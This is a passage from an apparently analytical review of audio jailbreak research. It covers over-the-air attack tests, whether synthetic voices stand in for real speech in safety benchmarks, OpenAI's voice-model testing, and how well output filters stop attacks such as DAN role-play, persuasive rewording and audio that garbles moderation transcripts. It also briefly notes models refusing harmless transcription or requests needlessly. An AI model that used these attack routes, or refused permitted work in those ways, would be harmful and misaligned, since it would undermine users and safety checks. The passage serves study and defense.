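*AudioJailbreak* reports the most detailed tests, held in a 10-by-4-metre room with an air conditioner, a ticking clock, and traffic and conversation outside. A Xiaodu smart speaker played attack audio based on harmful requests, and an iPhone 15 Plus recorded it from two metres away. When the audio was prepared using simulated rooms, 88% of the attacks on the model Qwen-Audio worked in at least one of ten tries. Audio prepared without simulated rooms succeeded much less often.

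A second attack targeted other people's conversations. One loudspeaker played an innocent question, and another then played audio intended to make the model reply with a fixed, rude refusal. The attack never worked over the air when the audio was prepared without simulated rooms. With simulated rooms, it worked at least once in ten tries for every question when the loudspeakers stood on opposite sides of the phone, and for 70% of questions when they stood on the same side.

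The team also tried this second attack on eight models at three distances.

| Distance | Share of all tries that worked | Share of questions for which at least one of ten tries worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66–84% | 94–100% |
| 2 metres | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 metres | 22–44% | 30–70% |

The range of 30% to 70% at three metres is therefore how often the models said a rude stock phrase. It does not show how often they would give harmful answers. The team suggests that forcing a fixed phrase is easier than obtaining detailed harmful instructions, partly because safety training rarely covers such phrases.

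Repeating the attack helped less than it would have if every try had the same, independent chance of working. For BLSP, one of the eight models, 40% of tries worked at three metres. At that rate, at least one of ten independent tries would work for more than 99% of questions, but the actual figure was 66%. All ten tries failed on about a third of the questions, while on the rest about 60% of tries worked on average.

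For six of the eight models, the success rate fell by exactly 16 percentage points between one and two metres and by exactly 24 between two and three. Separate measurements rarely agree so closely, so the figures for individual models may be unreliable. The general decline with distance is consistent with acoustics.

Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, tested attack audio that they had not prepared for playback. They played nine attack sounds in a quiet place, recorded them with an iPhone 12, and gave the recordings to SALMONN 7B together with written harmful requests. The paper gives the distance as "4s", apparently a misprint. The average success rate fell from 30.0% to 12.8%, and the drop for individual sounds ranged from 6.7 to 43.3 percentage points. Playback reduced success more on average than removing short pieces of the audio or running it through noise-reduction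 software. Because the harmful requests were in writing, the drop must come from damage to the attack sounds.

Playback had much less effect on attacks that depend mainly on wording. In *'From Prompt to Perturbation'*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) hid harmful requests among harmless ones and presented them in synthetic speech, often with added noise or other edits. They played the audio on an iPhone 15 Pro Max in a quiet room of about 20 square metres and recorded it with a MacBook Pro 1.5 metres away.

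| Model | Uploaded directly | Played and recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.7% | 75.2% |
| Whisper with Qwen2 | 83.4% | 78.5% |

The paper's figure caption gives slightly different playback rates, including 82.7% for GPT-4o, but the differences are too small to matter here. The rates for uploaded audio come from the most successful round of a search for working attacks, so they are probably a little too high. The true effect of playback may therefore be even smaller than it appears in the table.

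The *AudioJailbreak* results fit this pattern. The paper also tested VoiceJailbreak, an earlier method that relies on storytelling in ordinary speech, and found that its attacks succeeded about as often when played aloud as when uploaded as files. A room can remove some detail from ordinary speech without changing the message, but it may defeat an attack that depends on small features of the sound.

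Neither result matches the large rise that Roh and colleagues found when they added simulated reverberation to plain requests. But an attack that already succeeds about 80% of the time has little room to improve, so these tests could not have shown a rise that large. A better test would play plain requests that models usually refuse.

### Why one real room is not enough

The success of *AudioJailbreak* in a real room shows that simulated rooms were realistic enough for preparing an attack, which is similar to using them as training data. It does not confirm that they were accurate, because the attack had to tolerate many different simulated rooms and could work in the real one even if none of them matched it closely. To show that a simulated room gives the right attack success rate, researchers would need to test the same audio in a real room and in a simulation of that particular room, then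 compare the results.

Testing in only one room also can't measure how results differ between rooms, however many requests the researchers use. Suppose that the average attack success rate across all rooms is 30%, and that the rates in individual rooms have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Testing 50 requests in one room then estimates the average with a standard error of about 12 points. Increasing the number of requests to 500 reduces the error only to about 10 points. Splitting the 500 requests evenly across ten rooms requires the same number of recordings but reduces the error to about 4 points.

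The playback and recording devices also matter. *AudioJailbreak* and Huang and colleagues used different loudspeakers and microphones at different distances, and neither test had a person speaking in the room. A loudspeaker sends out sound in a different pattern from a human mouth. A smart speaker with several microphones might also reduce reverberation that a single phone microphone would leave in the recording.

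The method that Szöke and colleagues used for speech recognition would work for a jailbreak benchmark. Researchers could play a sample of Multi-AudioJail's unedited clips in several furnished rooms and measure the impulse response and background noise at each microphone. They could then create two simulated versions of each recording, one with the measured response and noise and one with the image method. Using the same requests throughout would make real effects easier to detect, as *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026) explains for speech recognition. If a model gave harmful answers to nearly the same requests in the measured-response versions as in the room recordings, researchers could use measured responses to test the rest of the benchmark without playing every clip aloud. They would still need a smaller number of recordings of people speaking in the same rooms to find out how much loudspeaker playback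 differs from live speech.

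## Speech recognition tests that pair synthetic and real speech

Few safety tests present the same harmful requests in both human and synthetic speech. Speech recognition researchers have many more such pairs, because they can use any recording that comes with a transcript. A text-to-speech program reads the transcript aloud, a recogniser transcribes both versions, and software counts the errors in each. The transcript provides the correct answer, so the test doesn't need a judge model that might mislabel results, and the sentences are harmless, so anyone can record them. The score is also finer than a jailbreak's success or failure, because it measures the share of words the recogniser gets wrong, such as two out of ten.

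### Copies of 507 Turkish recordings

The most detailed of these tests is the Turkish one by Tuncer and colleagues. The 507 originals came from Common Voice, a public collection in which volunteers read sentences into their own devices, and the team used the text-to-speech program XTTS-v2 to make increasingly close copies of each one:

- **Stock voice:** one of four built-in voices reads the sentence.
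- **Matched pitch:** the built-in voice closest in pitch to the real speaker reads it.
- **Clone:** a clone of the speaker's voice, made from a different recording, reads it.
- **Clone with channel:** software gives the clone the frequency balance, background noise and loudness of the original recording, then compresses it as an MP3.
- **Clone with channel and speaking rate:** the program also matches the speed of the original.

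Two further versions help to separate the causes. One applies the channel to the stock voice. The other clones the speaker from the same recording it is meant to copy, which sets an upper limit on what cloning can achieve. Common Voice did not identify the speakers, so the team used voice-comparison software to find a second recording that was probably by the same person. They repeated the main steps with two other programs, Chatterbox and VoxCPM2. Six recognisers transcribed every version, and a larger panel of 19 served as a check.

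### Four levels of agreement and the worth of a test set

Tuncer and colleagues measured agreement between synthetic and real speech at four levels, and set a pass mark for each before computing any results.

- **Ranking:** whether the recognisers come in the same order. The measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The pass mark is 0.80, and at least 90% of the pairs that differ significantly must also keep their order.
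- **Absolute error:** the word error rate on synthetic speech minus the rate on real speech. It must be within 2 percentage points for at least 80% of the recognisers.
- **Sentence difficulty:** whether the same sentences are hard in both versions. The rank correlation between the two sets of sentence scores must be at least 0.60. False alarms, in which a recogniser makes an error only on the synthetic version, must not exceed 20% of cases.
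- **Calibration:** whether a simple correction would work. The team fitted a straight line that predicts real error rates from synthetic ones, leaving out one recogniser at a time, and tested it on the one left out. The average miss must be no more than 3 points.

The first three levels correspond to the three questions about a jailbreak test, which concern rankings, success rates and individual requests. Calibration matters because a test whose scores are always five points too low is still useful to someone who knows about the error and can correct for it.

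The team also expressed the absolute error as a number of recordings. The worth of a synthetic test set S is the number n for which

E|Ŵ(n) − W| = |W(S) − W|,

where W is a recogniser's word error rate on all the real recordings, Ŵ(n) its rate on n of them drawn at random, W(S) its rate on the synthetic set, and E the average over many random draws. The team then averaged over recognisers. A set worth 50 is as far from the true error rate as a random sample of 50 real recordings would typically be.

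The worth of a synthetic set falls quickly as the gap grows. It is roughly 2σ²/(πg²), where σ is the standard deviation of the error rate across sentences and g is the gap. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a synthetic set that is 4 points off is worth about 25 recordings, and one that is 2 points off is worth about 100. More synthetic sentences would not help much, because the gap is a consistent error that does not average out.

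Like a correct success rate, a high worth does not mean that the synthetic set finds the right sentences.

### The effects of cloning and channel matching

The table shows the main results. Agreement is the rank correlation for sentence difficulty with six recognisers.

| Version | Agreement | Worth, 6 recognisers | Worth, 19 recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS stock voice | .38 | 9 | 10 |
| XTTS stock voice with channel | .35 | 45 | 43 |
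| XTTS clone | .44 | 32 | 60 |
| XTTS clone with channel | .44 | 19 | 22 |
| Chatterbox stock voice | .41 | 56 | 66 |
| Chatterbox stock voice with channel | .35 | 26 | 21 |
| Chatterbox clone | .55 | 21 | 23 |
| Chatterbox clone with channel | .50 | 122 | 70 |
| VoxCPM2 stock voice | .50 | 2 | 2 |
| VoxCPM2 clone | .62 | 3 | 4 |
| VoxCPM2 clone with channel | .57 | 7 | 8 |
| The same real recordings | 1 | 251 | 309 |

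Even the 507 real recordings provide only as much information as 251 randomly chosen ones would, because the team selected recordings that had a speaker match instead of sampling at random from the larger set that defines the true rate.

Cloning mainly improved agreement on which sentences are hard. The gain was significant for Chatterbox (.41 to .55) and VoxCPM2 (.50 to .62). For XTTS it was smaller and could have been due to chance, although cloning from the target recording itself raised agreement to .51. Matching only the speaker's pitch did not improve agreement and made the overall error rate less accurate.

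The channel affected the error rate instead, and matching it helped only where the synthetic speech was too easy. The XTTS stock voice was 5.7 points too easy, and adding the channel reduced the average gap to 1.9 points and raised the worth from 9 to 45. The Chatterbox stock voice was already close to real speech, so adding the channel made it too hard and reduced its worth from 56 to 26. Adding the speaking rate to the XTTS clone made it 13.5 points too hard, perhaps because the program's speed control damaged the words.

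Adding ordinary background noise to synthetic speech can also correct the error rate without making the same sentences hard as in real speech. The error rate for Piper, a fourth text-to-speech program, was 8.6 points too low. Adding noise or measured room reverberation from standard collections raised Piper's worth from 4 to between 31 and 39, but lowered agreement from .48 to about .40. A jailbreak test that adds generic reverberation to a clean voice could likewise produce a realistic success rate even if different requests succeed than would with real recordings.

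The two measures can diverge widely. VoxCPM2 clones had the best agreement in the table but were so easy to transcribe that they were worth only three recordings. The XTTS stock voice with channel had some of the worst agreement and was worth 45.

The best copy, a Chatterbox clone with the original channel, was worth 122 recordings with six recognisers and 70 with 19. Tuncer and colleagues compare it with the XTTS stock voice, which was worth about 10, but much of the difference comes from the choice of program. Chatterbox's own stock voice was worth 66 with 19 recognisers, almost as much as the best copy. The figure of 122 has a 95% confidence interval of 49 to 239, and it is probably somewhat inflated by chance because it is the highest of about 15 versions.

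The team repeated the Chatterbox steps on 507 recordings from VoxForge, another collection of Turkish read speech, in which each recording session identifies its speaker. Cloning again improved agreement, from .31 to .50, and raised the worth from 8 (interval 3 to 18) to 52 (30 to 76). Adding the channel made little further difference (54). The stock voice was 4.5 points too hard here, although the same program had been close to real speech on Common Voice. A text-to-speech program that suits one set of recordings may not suit another.

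Some of the remaining disagreement comes from randomness in the synthesis. When the team generated the same XTTS clones a second time, the two versions agreed at only .69. The difference between a real recording and its closest clone was unrelated to speaking rate, background noise or pauses, and only weakly related to sentence length. Tuncer and colleagues suspect that the rest of the disagreement comes from small differences in how a person articulates a particular sentence.

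### Do synthetic voices rank systems correctly?

Ranking was the easiest level to get right. With six recognisers, every Chatterbox version of the Common Voice recordings gave the correct order. With 19 recognisers, tau ranged from .78 for the VoxCPM2 stock voice (about 19 of the 171 pairs of recognisers in the wrong order) to .95 for the Chatterbox clone (about 4 pairs).

Costa-jussà, Yu and colleagues (2024) report a less favourable result in *2M-BELEBELE*. They compared three recognisers in 22 languages on human recordings and on synthetic readings of the same sentences by one text-to-speech system, MMS. The recognisers' ranking changed in ten languages, including French and Spanish but not English. In Spanish, Whisper had the lowest word error rate on human speech (3.4%, against 6.3% for SeamlessM4T), but SeamlessM4T had the lowest on synthetic speech (9.1%, against 10.0% for Whisper).

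Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech is unreliable for comparing models. The disagreement looks smaller when counted by pairs of recognisers. Each language has three pairs, or 66 in all, and 56 kept the same order on synthetic and human speech. One of the other ten, in Swahili, became a tie. These counts are equivalent to an average tau of about .70, which is still below the Turkish study's threshold. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since SeamlessM4T and the third recogniser were less than a point apart on human speech in Hindi and Romanian, but chance is a less likely explanation for the Spanish reversal.

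Agreement among several synthetic voices is weaker evidence than agreement with human speech. Chen and colleagues tested six voice assistants on harmless questions in five synthetic voices from three programs and reported a consistent ranking. The assistants in first, fifth and sixth place were the same for every voice, but the order of the other three varied. LLaMA-Omni was second or joint second with four of the voices and fourth with the other. All five voices could also share a fault that real speech does not have. The team's separate comparison with human recordings, in which only two neighbouring assistants changed places, better supports using synthetic voices to rank assistants.

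Rankings are less reliable when one of the systems was trained on synthetic speech. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small Whisper model on real children's speech or on clones of children's voices, using one collection of children telling stories and another of science lessons. The table shows the word error rates, in percent, on new speakers from the same collection.

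| Training speech | Real children | Cloned children |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, real | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Stories, cloned | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Science lessons, real | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Science lessons, cloned | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In both collections, the model that is worse at understanding real children scores better on the synthetic test. The same could happen in a safety test if a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests in synthetic voices and then tests it with similar voices. The model might refuse requests in those voices but still comply when a real person makes them.

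### False alarms and missed failures

False alarms in testing waste developers' effort on problems that human speakers would not encounter. Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, measured how often they occur, using 21,925 English sentences with human recordings, four text-to-speech programs and five recognisers. They counted a test case as a false alarm if a recogniser transcribed the human recording correctly but the synthetic one incorrectly, and at least one other recogniser also failed on the synthetic version.

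Between 21% and 34% of all synthetic test cases were false alarms for every recogniser except Vosk. Vosk's figure was 12.7%, but it performed so poorly on one of the two sets of human recordings that the comparison could not reveal many false alarms. The share of failures that were false alarms must be higher than these figures, since many test cases did not fail.

The synthetic voices were mostly harder to transcribe than the human recordings, with an average word error rate of 0.27 compared with 0.10. In one example, a voice pronounced the "r" in "officers" so weakly that the transcript read "offices". The rate of false alarms depended heavily on the program. It was 17% for Google's text-to-speech and 32% for the older, robotic-sounding eSpeak.

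Newer synthetic voices still cause false alarms. In the Turkish test, between 23% and 29% of cases were false alarms for the various XTTS versions, above the 20% limit for passing. Tuncer and colleagues counted any error that occurred only on the synthetic version, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from tests that require a second recogniser to confirm each error.

Synthetic tests that miss failures on human speech are a more serious problem for safety. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a large gap of this kind while building WildASR, a speech recognition benchmark made from human recordings. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 21.7% on English-speaking children but only 3.7% when a text-to-speech program read the same transcripts in childlike voices. The synthetic test would therefore have revealed at most about one in six of the errors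 that occurred with the children.

The synthetic voices had a child's pitch but lacked a child's hesitations and unsteady articulation. Tay and colleagues report the comparison for only one recogniser and one text-to-speech program, but Goodarzi and colleagues found a similar gap with cloned voices. Before further training, their small Whisper model had an error rate of 19.8% on real children telling stories and 7.7% on clones. That comparison is less strict, because the two sets used different sentences and the team had removed words such as "um" from the clones' scripts.

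Most paired tests use human speech that is read aloud, but edits can affect spontaneous speech more. Tay and colleagues applied the same simulated conditions to read and spontaneous English speech and averaged the word error rates of seven recognisers. Reverberation raised the rate from 4.1% to 9.5% on read sentences and from 19.9% to 31.9% on conversations. Inserting short bursts of noise between stretches of speech raised it to 6.7% on read sentences and 87.6% on conversations. The recordings came from different collections, so spontaneity may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a jailbreak test that adds noise to a request read aloud could greatly underestimate how often the same noise would garble a request made in conversation.

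### When recognisers know the test recordings

Real recordings are also an imperfect standard, because developers may have tuned their recognisers to popular public recordings. One sign of this is that a recogniser repeats a mistake in the official transcript, writing words the speaker did not say. Ayllon and colleagues tested 11 recognisers from a public leaderboard and found evidence of such tuning in most of them. The behaviour largely disappeared when a generic synthetic voice read the same text.

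*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) links the behaviour partly to the speakers' voices. Cloned voices of speakers from the test sets produced similar behaviour to the original recordings, while generic voices produced much less of it in many recognisers.

Real speech can look easier to recognise than it is when a recogniser is familiar with it from training, and this may explain part of the gap between real and synthetic speech. One of the six main recognisers in the Turkish test had trained on Common Voice, which may have helped it on the real recordings. This is a reason to give weight to the VoxForge results. Human recordings of harmful requests could become familiar to models in the same way if researchers published them and developers trained models on them.

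### From misheard words to harmful answers

*VoxMind* goes beyond transcription and tests whether a voice agent acts correctly on what it hears. The seven-point gap between synthetic and human recordings means that the agent chose the right software tool for 11 fewer human recordings. It also filled in the details correctly for 101 of the 150 synthetic requests and 91 of the human ones. The paper does not give separate results for the 60 human recordings with stuttering, hesitation or noise. If those recordings account for the whole gap in tool choice, the agent did just as well on ordinary human readings as on synthetic ones. The synthetic score may also be inflated, because the agent had trained on speech from a later version of the same text-to-speech program.

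Results from speech recognition carry over most directly to transcribe-first systems. Suppose the language model always chooses the most likely next word and the judge always gives the same answer the same label. The human and synthetic versions of a request can then have different outcomes only if their transcripts differ. If the transcripts differ for 40 of 400 requests, the attack success rates for human and synthetic speech can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The actual difference is likely to be smaller, because many transcription errors do not change the answer.

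No such limit applies to a direct model, and mishearing alone can push its measured success rate either way. If the share of misheard requests rises by d, while s and f (the shares of understood and misheard requests that get an answer labelled harmful) stay the same, the measured attack success rate changes by

d × (f − s).

The table shows three invented cases in which the share of misheard requests rises from 10% to 40%.

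| Understood requests labelled harmful (s) | Misheard requests labelled harmful (f) | Attack success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 37% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 15% | 3.3% | 7.2% |

The first model often complies with requests that it understands, so mishearing makes it look safer. The third model nearly always refuses them, so mishearing makes it look less safe. A test using a synthetic voice that is too easy to understand would therefore overestimate the success rate for the first model and underestimate it for the third.

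The sound can also change how a model responds to words it has understood. The waveform edits by Feng and colleagues apparently had this effect on Audio Flamingo 3, but a speech recognition test of those clips would have shown almost no errors.

How well an assistant understands speech can be a poor guide to how often it refuses harmful requests. In VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues tested DiVA and LLaMA-Omni, which both use the encoder from Whisper large-v3 and have closely related language models. Their answers to one set of harmless spoken questions scored 3.67 and 3.70 out of 5, but DiVA refused 98.3% of the harmful spoken requests and LLaMA-Omni rarely refused. DiVA did better on some other harmless questions, which suggests a difference in speech understanding, but one far too small to explain the gap in refusals. A more likely cause is the training each assistant received after its developers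 added speech.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) also points to processing after the sound has entered the language model, although all of its tests used synthetic speech. A model may recognize every word correctly and still misjudge the request. *AOR-Bench* includes sentences that seem harmful by themselves but are harmless given the background sounds, and a model that ignores those sounds may refuse needlessly.

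Refusals can even distort the word error rate. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested models on speech from people with dysarthria, a motor disorder that makes speech less clear. When the instructions described the speaker's condition, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings, up from 2.4% without the description. It refused 52% of short commands meant for a digital assistant, apparently because it treated them as instructions to itself. Each refusal counts as a string of wrong words, so a researcher who asks a direct model to transcribe harmful requests could mistake safety refusals for recognition errors. Using a separate recogniser avoids this problem, but measures only how clear the words are to that recogniser.

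Error rates measured on everyday sentences may not apply to every kind of harmful request. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, the word error rate on unsafe synthetic speech showed no clear trend with the severity of the harm, but it was noticeably higher for speech about self-harm. Researchers who use recognition error rates to choose voices for a safety test should therefore measure those rates on the test's actual requests.

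The worth of a test set is easier to transfer, because it requires only a success rate for each kind of speech. For an attack that either succeeds or fails, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate with human speech, so the worth is roughly

2p(1 − p)/(πg²).

By this formula, the synthetic test in *JALMBench* is equivalent to about 55 human recordings for SALMONN, where the gap was 5.1 points, and about 180 for VITA-1.5, where it was 2.2. These figures are rough because they use the average for six speakers as the true rate. For GPT-4o-Audio, the gap is too small to give a meaningful estimate.

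*JALMBench* does not report how closely synthetic and natural recordings agree on individual requests, and the Turkish results are a reason not to assume that they agree closely. Even with its stock voice, Chatterbox speech put the six recognisers in the correct order, but its agreement with natural speech on which sentences were hard was only .41.

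## What is known about attacks on deployed voice products

The most important number for a developer or a regulator would be the deployed success rate, which is the share of spoken attacks on a product in use that get a harmful answer. Benchmarks don't measure this rate, because researchers choose the requests, the voices and the number of attempts. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-Live (July 2026) don't report it for either product.

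The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per attacker. If 100 people each make ten attempts to get instructions for a weapon, and each succeeds once, the rate is 10% per attempt but 100% per attacker.

Counting the attacks is difficult too, since a failed attack can look like an odd question. OpenAI uses its monitoring systems to measure prevalence, which is how often harmful content occurs across all use of a product. But the success rate of attacks can't be calculated from prevalence alone. One harmful answer in 10,000 conversations could come from a single attack that succeeded or from 100 attacks of which 99 failed. Monitoring may also undercount successful attacks, because a classifier that failed to block a harmful answer can fail to record it for the same reason.

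### Three routes of attack

An attacker who uploads an audio file controls every detail of what the product receives. They can generate a voice, edit it and throw away the versions that fail. Such an attacker would send synthetic and edited speech, so a test that uses it is realistic. The guitar response in Multi-AudioJail doesn't need to sound like any real room, as long as the answers counted as successes are actually harmful. This route also exists for products without an upload button, because software on a computer can feed a file to an app in place of the microphone.

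Even for uploaded files, results from one kind of system may not apply to another. *AudioJailbreak* converted jailbreaks written for text models into synthetic speech. Most still worked on systems that transcribe speech first, but on models that process audio directly they succeeded only 9.1% of the time on average, compared with 42.7% on text models.

Many smart speakers, in-car assistants and telephone lines accept only speech. A person speaking to one has less control over what it receives, because their accent, hesitations and surroundings all affect the audio. In a test, a synthetic voice stands in for that person, and its accuracy depends on how well it reproduces those features.

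Live speakers can also interrupt a model's answer, and OpenAI saw anecdotal signs that GPT-4o became less safe when they did, intentionally or not. A test that plays a single clip and waits for the reply would miss this. The problem may matter more for GPT-Live, which listens while it speaks and so lets users interrupt at any time. Some users who receive harmful answers aren't attempting an attack. For example, a person who talks about self-harm may be in distress.

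In the third route, an attacker plays sound near another person's device without knowing what the user will say or when they will finish. The *AudioJailbreak* team therefore designed its attacks to work after many different requests. The attacker may also need to disguise the sound, because the user can hear it. The paper's attacks largely failed against GPT-4o-Audio when the attacker controlled the whole input, but those added after someone else's request got the reply the attacker wanted between 13% and 34% of the time.

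An artificial attack sound is realistic for this route, but the request before it should come from a person. The attack also has to travel through the air, and it became less reliable with distance in the team's playback tests.

### How OpenAI tests its voice models

To test GPT-4o, OpenAI turned its existing written safety tests into speech with its own text-to-speech program, Voice Engine, and scored a transcript of each answer. The model scored 0.95 for avoiding unsafe answers on the written tests and 0.93 on the spoken ones. OpenAI warned that mistakes could come from the text-to-speech program as well as from the model, for example when the program had to read out an equation.

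More than 100 external red teamers, who look for ways to make a model misbehave, also tested GPT-4o. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. In the last of four phases, 65 of them held live conversations through the iPhone app, much as an ordinary user would. Of OpenAI's published tests, this was the closest to an attack on a finished product by live speech, but the GPT-4o system card gives no success rate for it. Such a rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because red teamers search for new weaknesses and return to the ones they find.

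By 2026, OpenAI was also testing with audio from real users. The table compares the older Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live-1 on the six categories that OpenAI tested with both real and synthetic prompts. Higher scores are safer.

| Category | Older model, real | GPT-Live-1, real | Older model, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
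| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

GPT-Live-1 has almost the same average on both sets, but the older model's averages differ by 17 points. The improvement from the older model to GPT-Live-1 is 22 points on the synthetic prompts and 4 on the other set. GPT-Live-1's similar averages therefore may not mean that synthetic prompts predict its behaviour with real users well.

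Differences in content may explain this. OpenAI generated the synthetic prompts from its safety policies, to cover clear risks and rare cases. The real conversations were often longer and more ambiguous, and some users kept pushing the model towards unsafe answers. OpenAI cautions that good results on the synthetic set "may not translate to production behavior".

Neither set estimates how often attacks succeed in deployment, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and did not weight them by how often they occur. It built the real set around cases that the older models had handled imperfectly, which may make the newer models look better by comparison. Such a set can also miss weaknesses that only the newer models have.

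It is also unclear how much the real set tests the effects of sound. OpenAI says it transcribed the users' audio and then generated the model's response, but doesn't specify whether the model received the recording or the transcript. If it received the transcript, the scores reflect what real users say but not their accents, background noise or microphones. OpenAI gives no separate results for accents or devices in either set.

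Red teamers tested GPT-Live in several languages with the product's other safeguards switched off. Their methods included childlike voices and altered audio. OpenAI reports that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes were robust, but gives no figures.

These results describe the July version. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1.

### Why a product's rate differs from its model's

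A product usually surrounds its model with other safeguards. A classifier may block the request before the model answers it, and another may block the answer before the user hears it. The success rate for the whole product is therefore

b · m · c,

where b is the share of attacks that get past the first classifier, m is the share of those that make the model give a harmful answer, and c is the share of those harmful answers that get past the second classifier. If the first classifier lets through half of the attacks, the model gives harmful answers to 20% of those, and the second classifier misses a tenth of the harmful answers, the product's success rate is 1%.

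Each share has to come from tests of the kind of attack in question, as *JALMBench* illustrates. It applied two output filters, Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, to answers from its 12 models. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Versions of each request | No filter | Llama Guard 3 | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 1 | 21.5 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
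| Role-play instructions (DAN) | 1 | 42.3 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| Harmful word moved from text to audio (SSJ) | 1 | 88.9 | 72.9 | 81.8 |
| Random audio edits (BoN) | Up to 600 | 54.2 | 37.8 | 42.0 |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | Up to 40 | 90.4 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Automatically refined wording (AdvWave) | Up to 30 | 96.2 | 81.0 | 80.6 |

Llama Guard 3 stopped about 98% of the plain requests that would otherwise have succeeded, but it reduced the success rate of AdvWave, the strongest attack, only from 96.2% to 81.0%. Azure was much weaker than Llama Guard 3 on plain requests but about as effective against AdvWave, so a test with only plain requests would exaggerate the difference between the two filters.

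Repeated attempts explain some of this, because an attacker with 30 or 40 versions of a request needs only one to get past both the model and the filter. But SSJ used one version of each request, and Llama Guard 3 stopped only 18% of the attacks that got past the model. Disguising the request may also make the harm in the answer harder for a filter to recognise. SSJ needs written input as well as audio, so it would not work on a device that accepts only speech.

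The filters had little effect on the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Those questions were harmless, so this does not show how often a filter would block a legitimate question about drugs or weapons. The team also tried written instructions telling the models to refuse harmful requests. The best of these, AdaShield, cut the success rate of persuasive rewording from 90.4% to 57.2%, a larger reduction than either filter achieved, but lowered multiple-choice accuracy by up to 6.3%. A product can use instructions and filters together, but the separate results do not show how well the combination would work.

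Some safeguards check a transcript of the audio, so a speaker's voice can affect the safeguard as well as the model. GPT-4o's moderation program, for example, may let a request through if the model understands it but the transcript is garbled. *AudioJailbreak* includes attacks that do this deliberately, with sounds or very fast speech that a recogniser cannot transcribe correctly. Ordinary speech could have the same effect by accident when people mumble or speak from across a room. Tests that use a clear synthetic voice might therefore make a moderation program look more effective than it would be for those speakers.

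GPT-Live has safeguards that work during the conversation. They can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken warning, show sources of support on the screen or end the call. This makes it harder to decide what counts as a successful attack. If a safeguard cuts off a dangerous answer halfway through, the user may have heard nothing useful or may already have heard the most important step. This problem does not arise in benchmarks that score complete written answers.

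Attacks can also succeed at different rates against products built on the same model. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), classifiers monitor conversations with GPT-Realtime-2 and can halt them, and developers can add their own safeguards. Outside researchers who test GPT-Realtime-2 through OpenAI's API may therefore be measuring both the model and some of these safeguards.

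GPT-Live passes harder requests to a second model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* gives GPT-5.5 as an example. OpenAI ran its July safety tests with this arrangement in place, to match how ChatGPT uses GPT-Live. But other developers can pair the API version with different models and tools and connect it to telephone lines, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. The July scores may not apply to a telephone service that uses another model for harder requests.

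### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Attacks using the regional English voices in Multi-AudioJail succeeded about 2.5% of the time on average. At that rate, an attacker has a 22% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, about 50% in 28, and 92% in 100.

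Real attempts are not independent. Some requests are much easier to refuse than others, so a failure suggests that the next attempt will probably fail too. Suppose that 95 of 100 requests never succeed and the other five succeed half of the time. The average is still 2.5% per attempt, but after 28 attempts at every request, only about five of the 100 have succeeded, compared with about 50 if attempts were independent. In the extreme case, a model that always chooses the most likely next word gives the same answer to the same clip every time, so repeating the clip doesn't help.

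If each request has its own fixed chance of success, using the average chance in the formula generally overestimates how many requests will eventually succeed, as it did for BLSP in the playback tests.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next. AdvWave does this by using the model's earlier answers to refine the wording. In *JALMBench*, it needed an average of 4.3 rounds to succeed, compared with 57.7 for random audio edits. With Azure's filter in place, these averages rose to 7.0 and 118.1. The averages exclude requests that never succeeded, so they understate the work an attacker should expect.

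Doubling the number of attempts an attack needs helps only if the product limits or discourages repeated attempts. OpenAI can end a GPT-Live call, make the service worse for people who repeatedly seek help with biological or chemical weapons, and take action against their accounts. An attacker who needs 118 attempts might lose access before succeeding, while one who needs seven might not. A benchmark that sends hundreds of clips without these penalties overestimates what one account could achieve, though an attacker may have several accounts.

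In *JALMBench*, attacks with success rates above 60% typically took at least 100 seconds per request, while some with rates of around 40% took about 10 seconds. *JALMBench* describes the slower attacks as impractical in the real world. That may be true for someone standing beside another person's smart speaker, but an attacker who prepares an audio file in advance can easily wait that long.

### Average voices and the attacker's best voice

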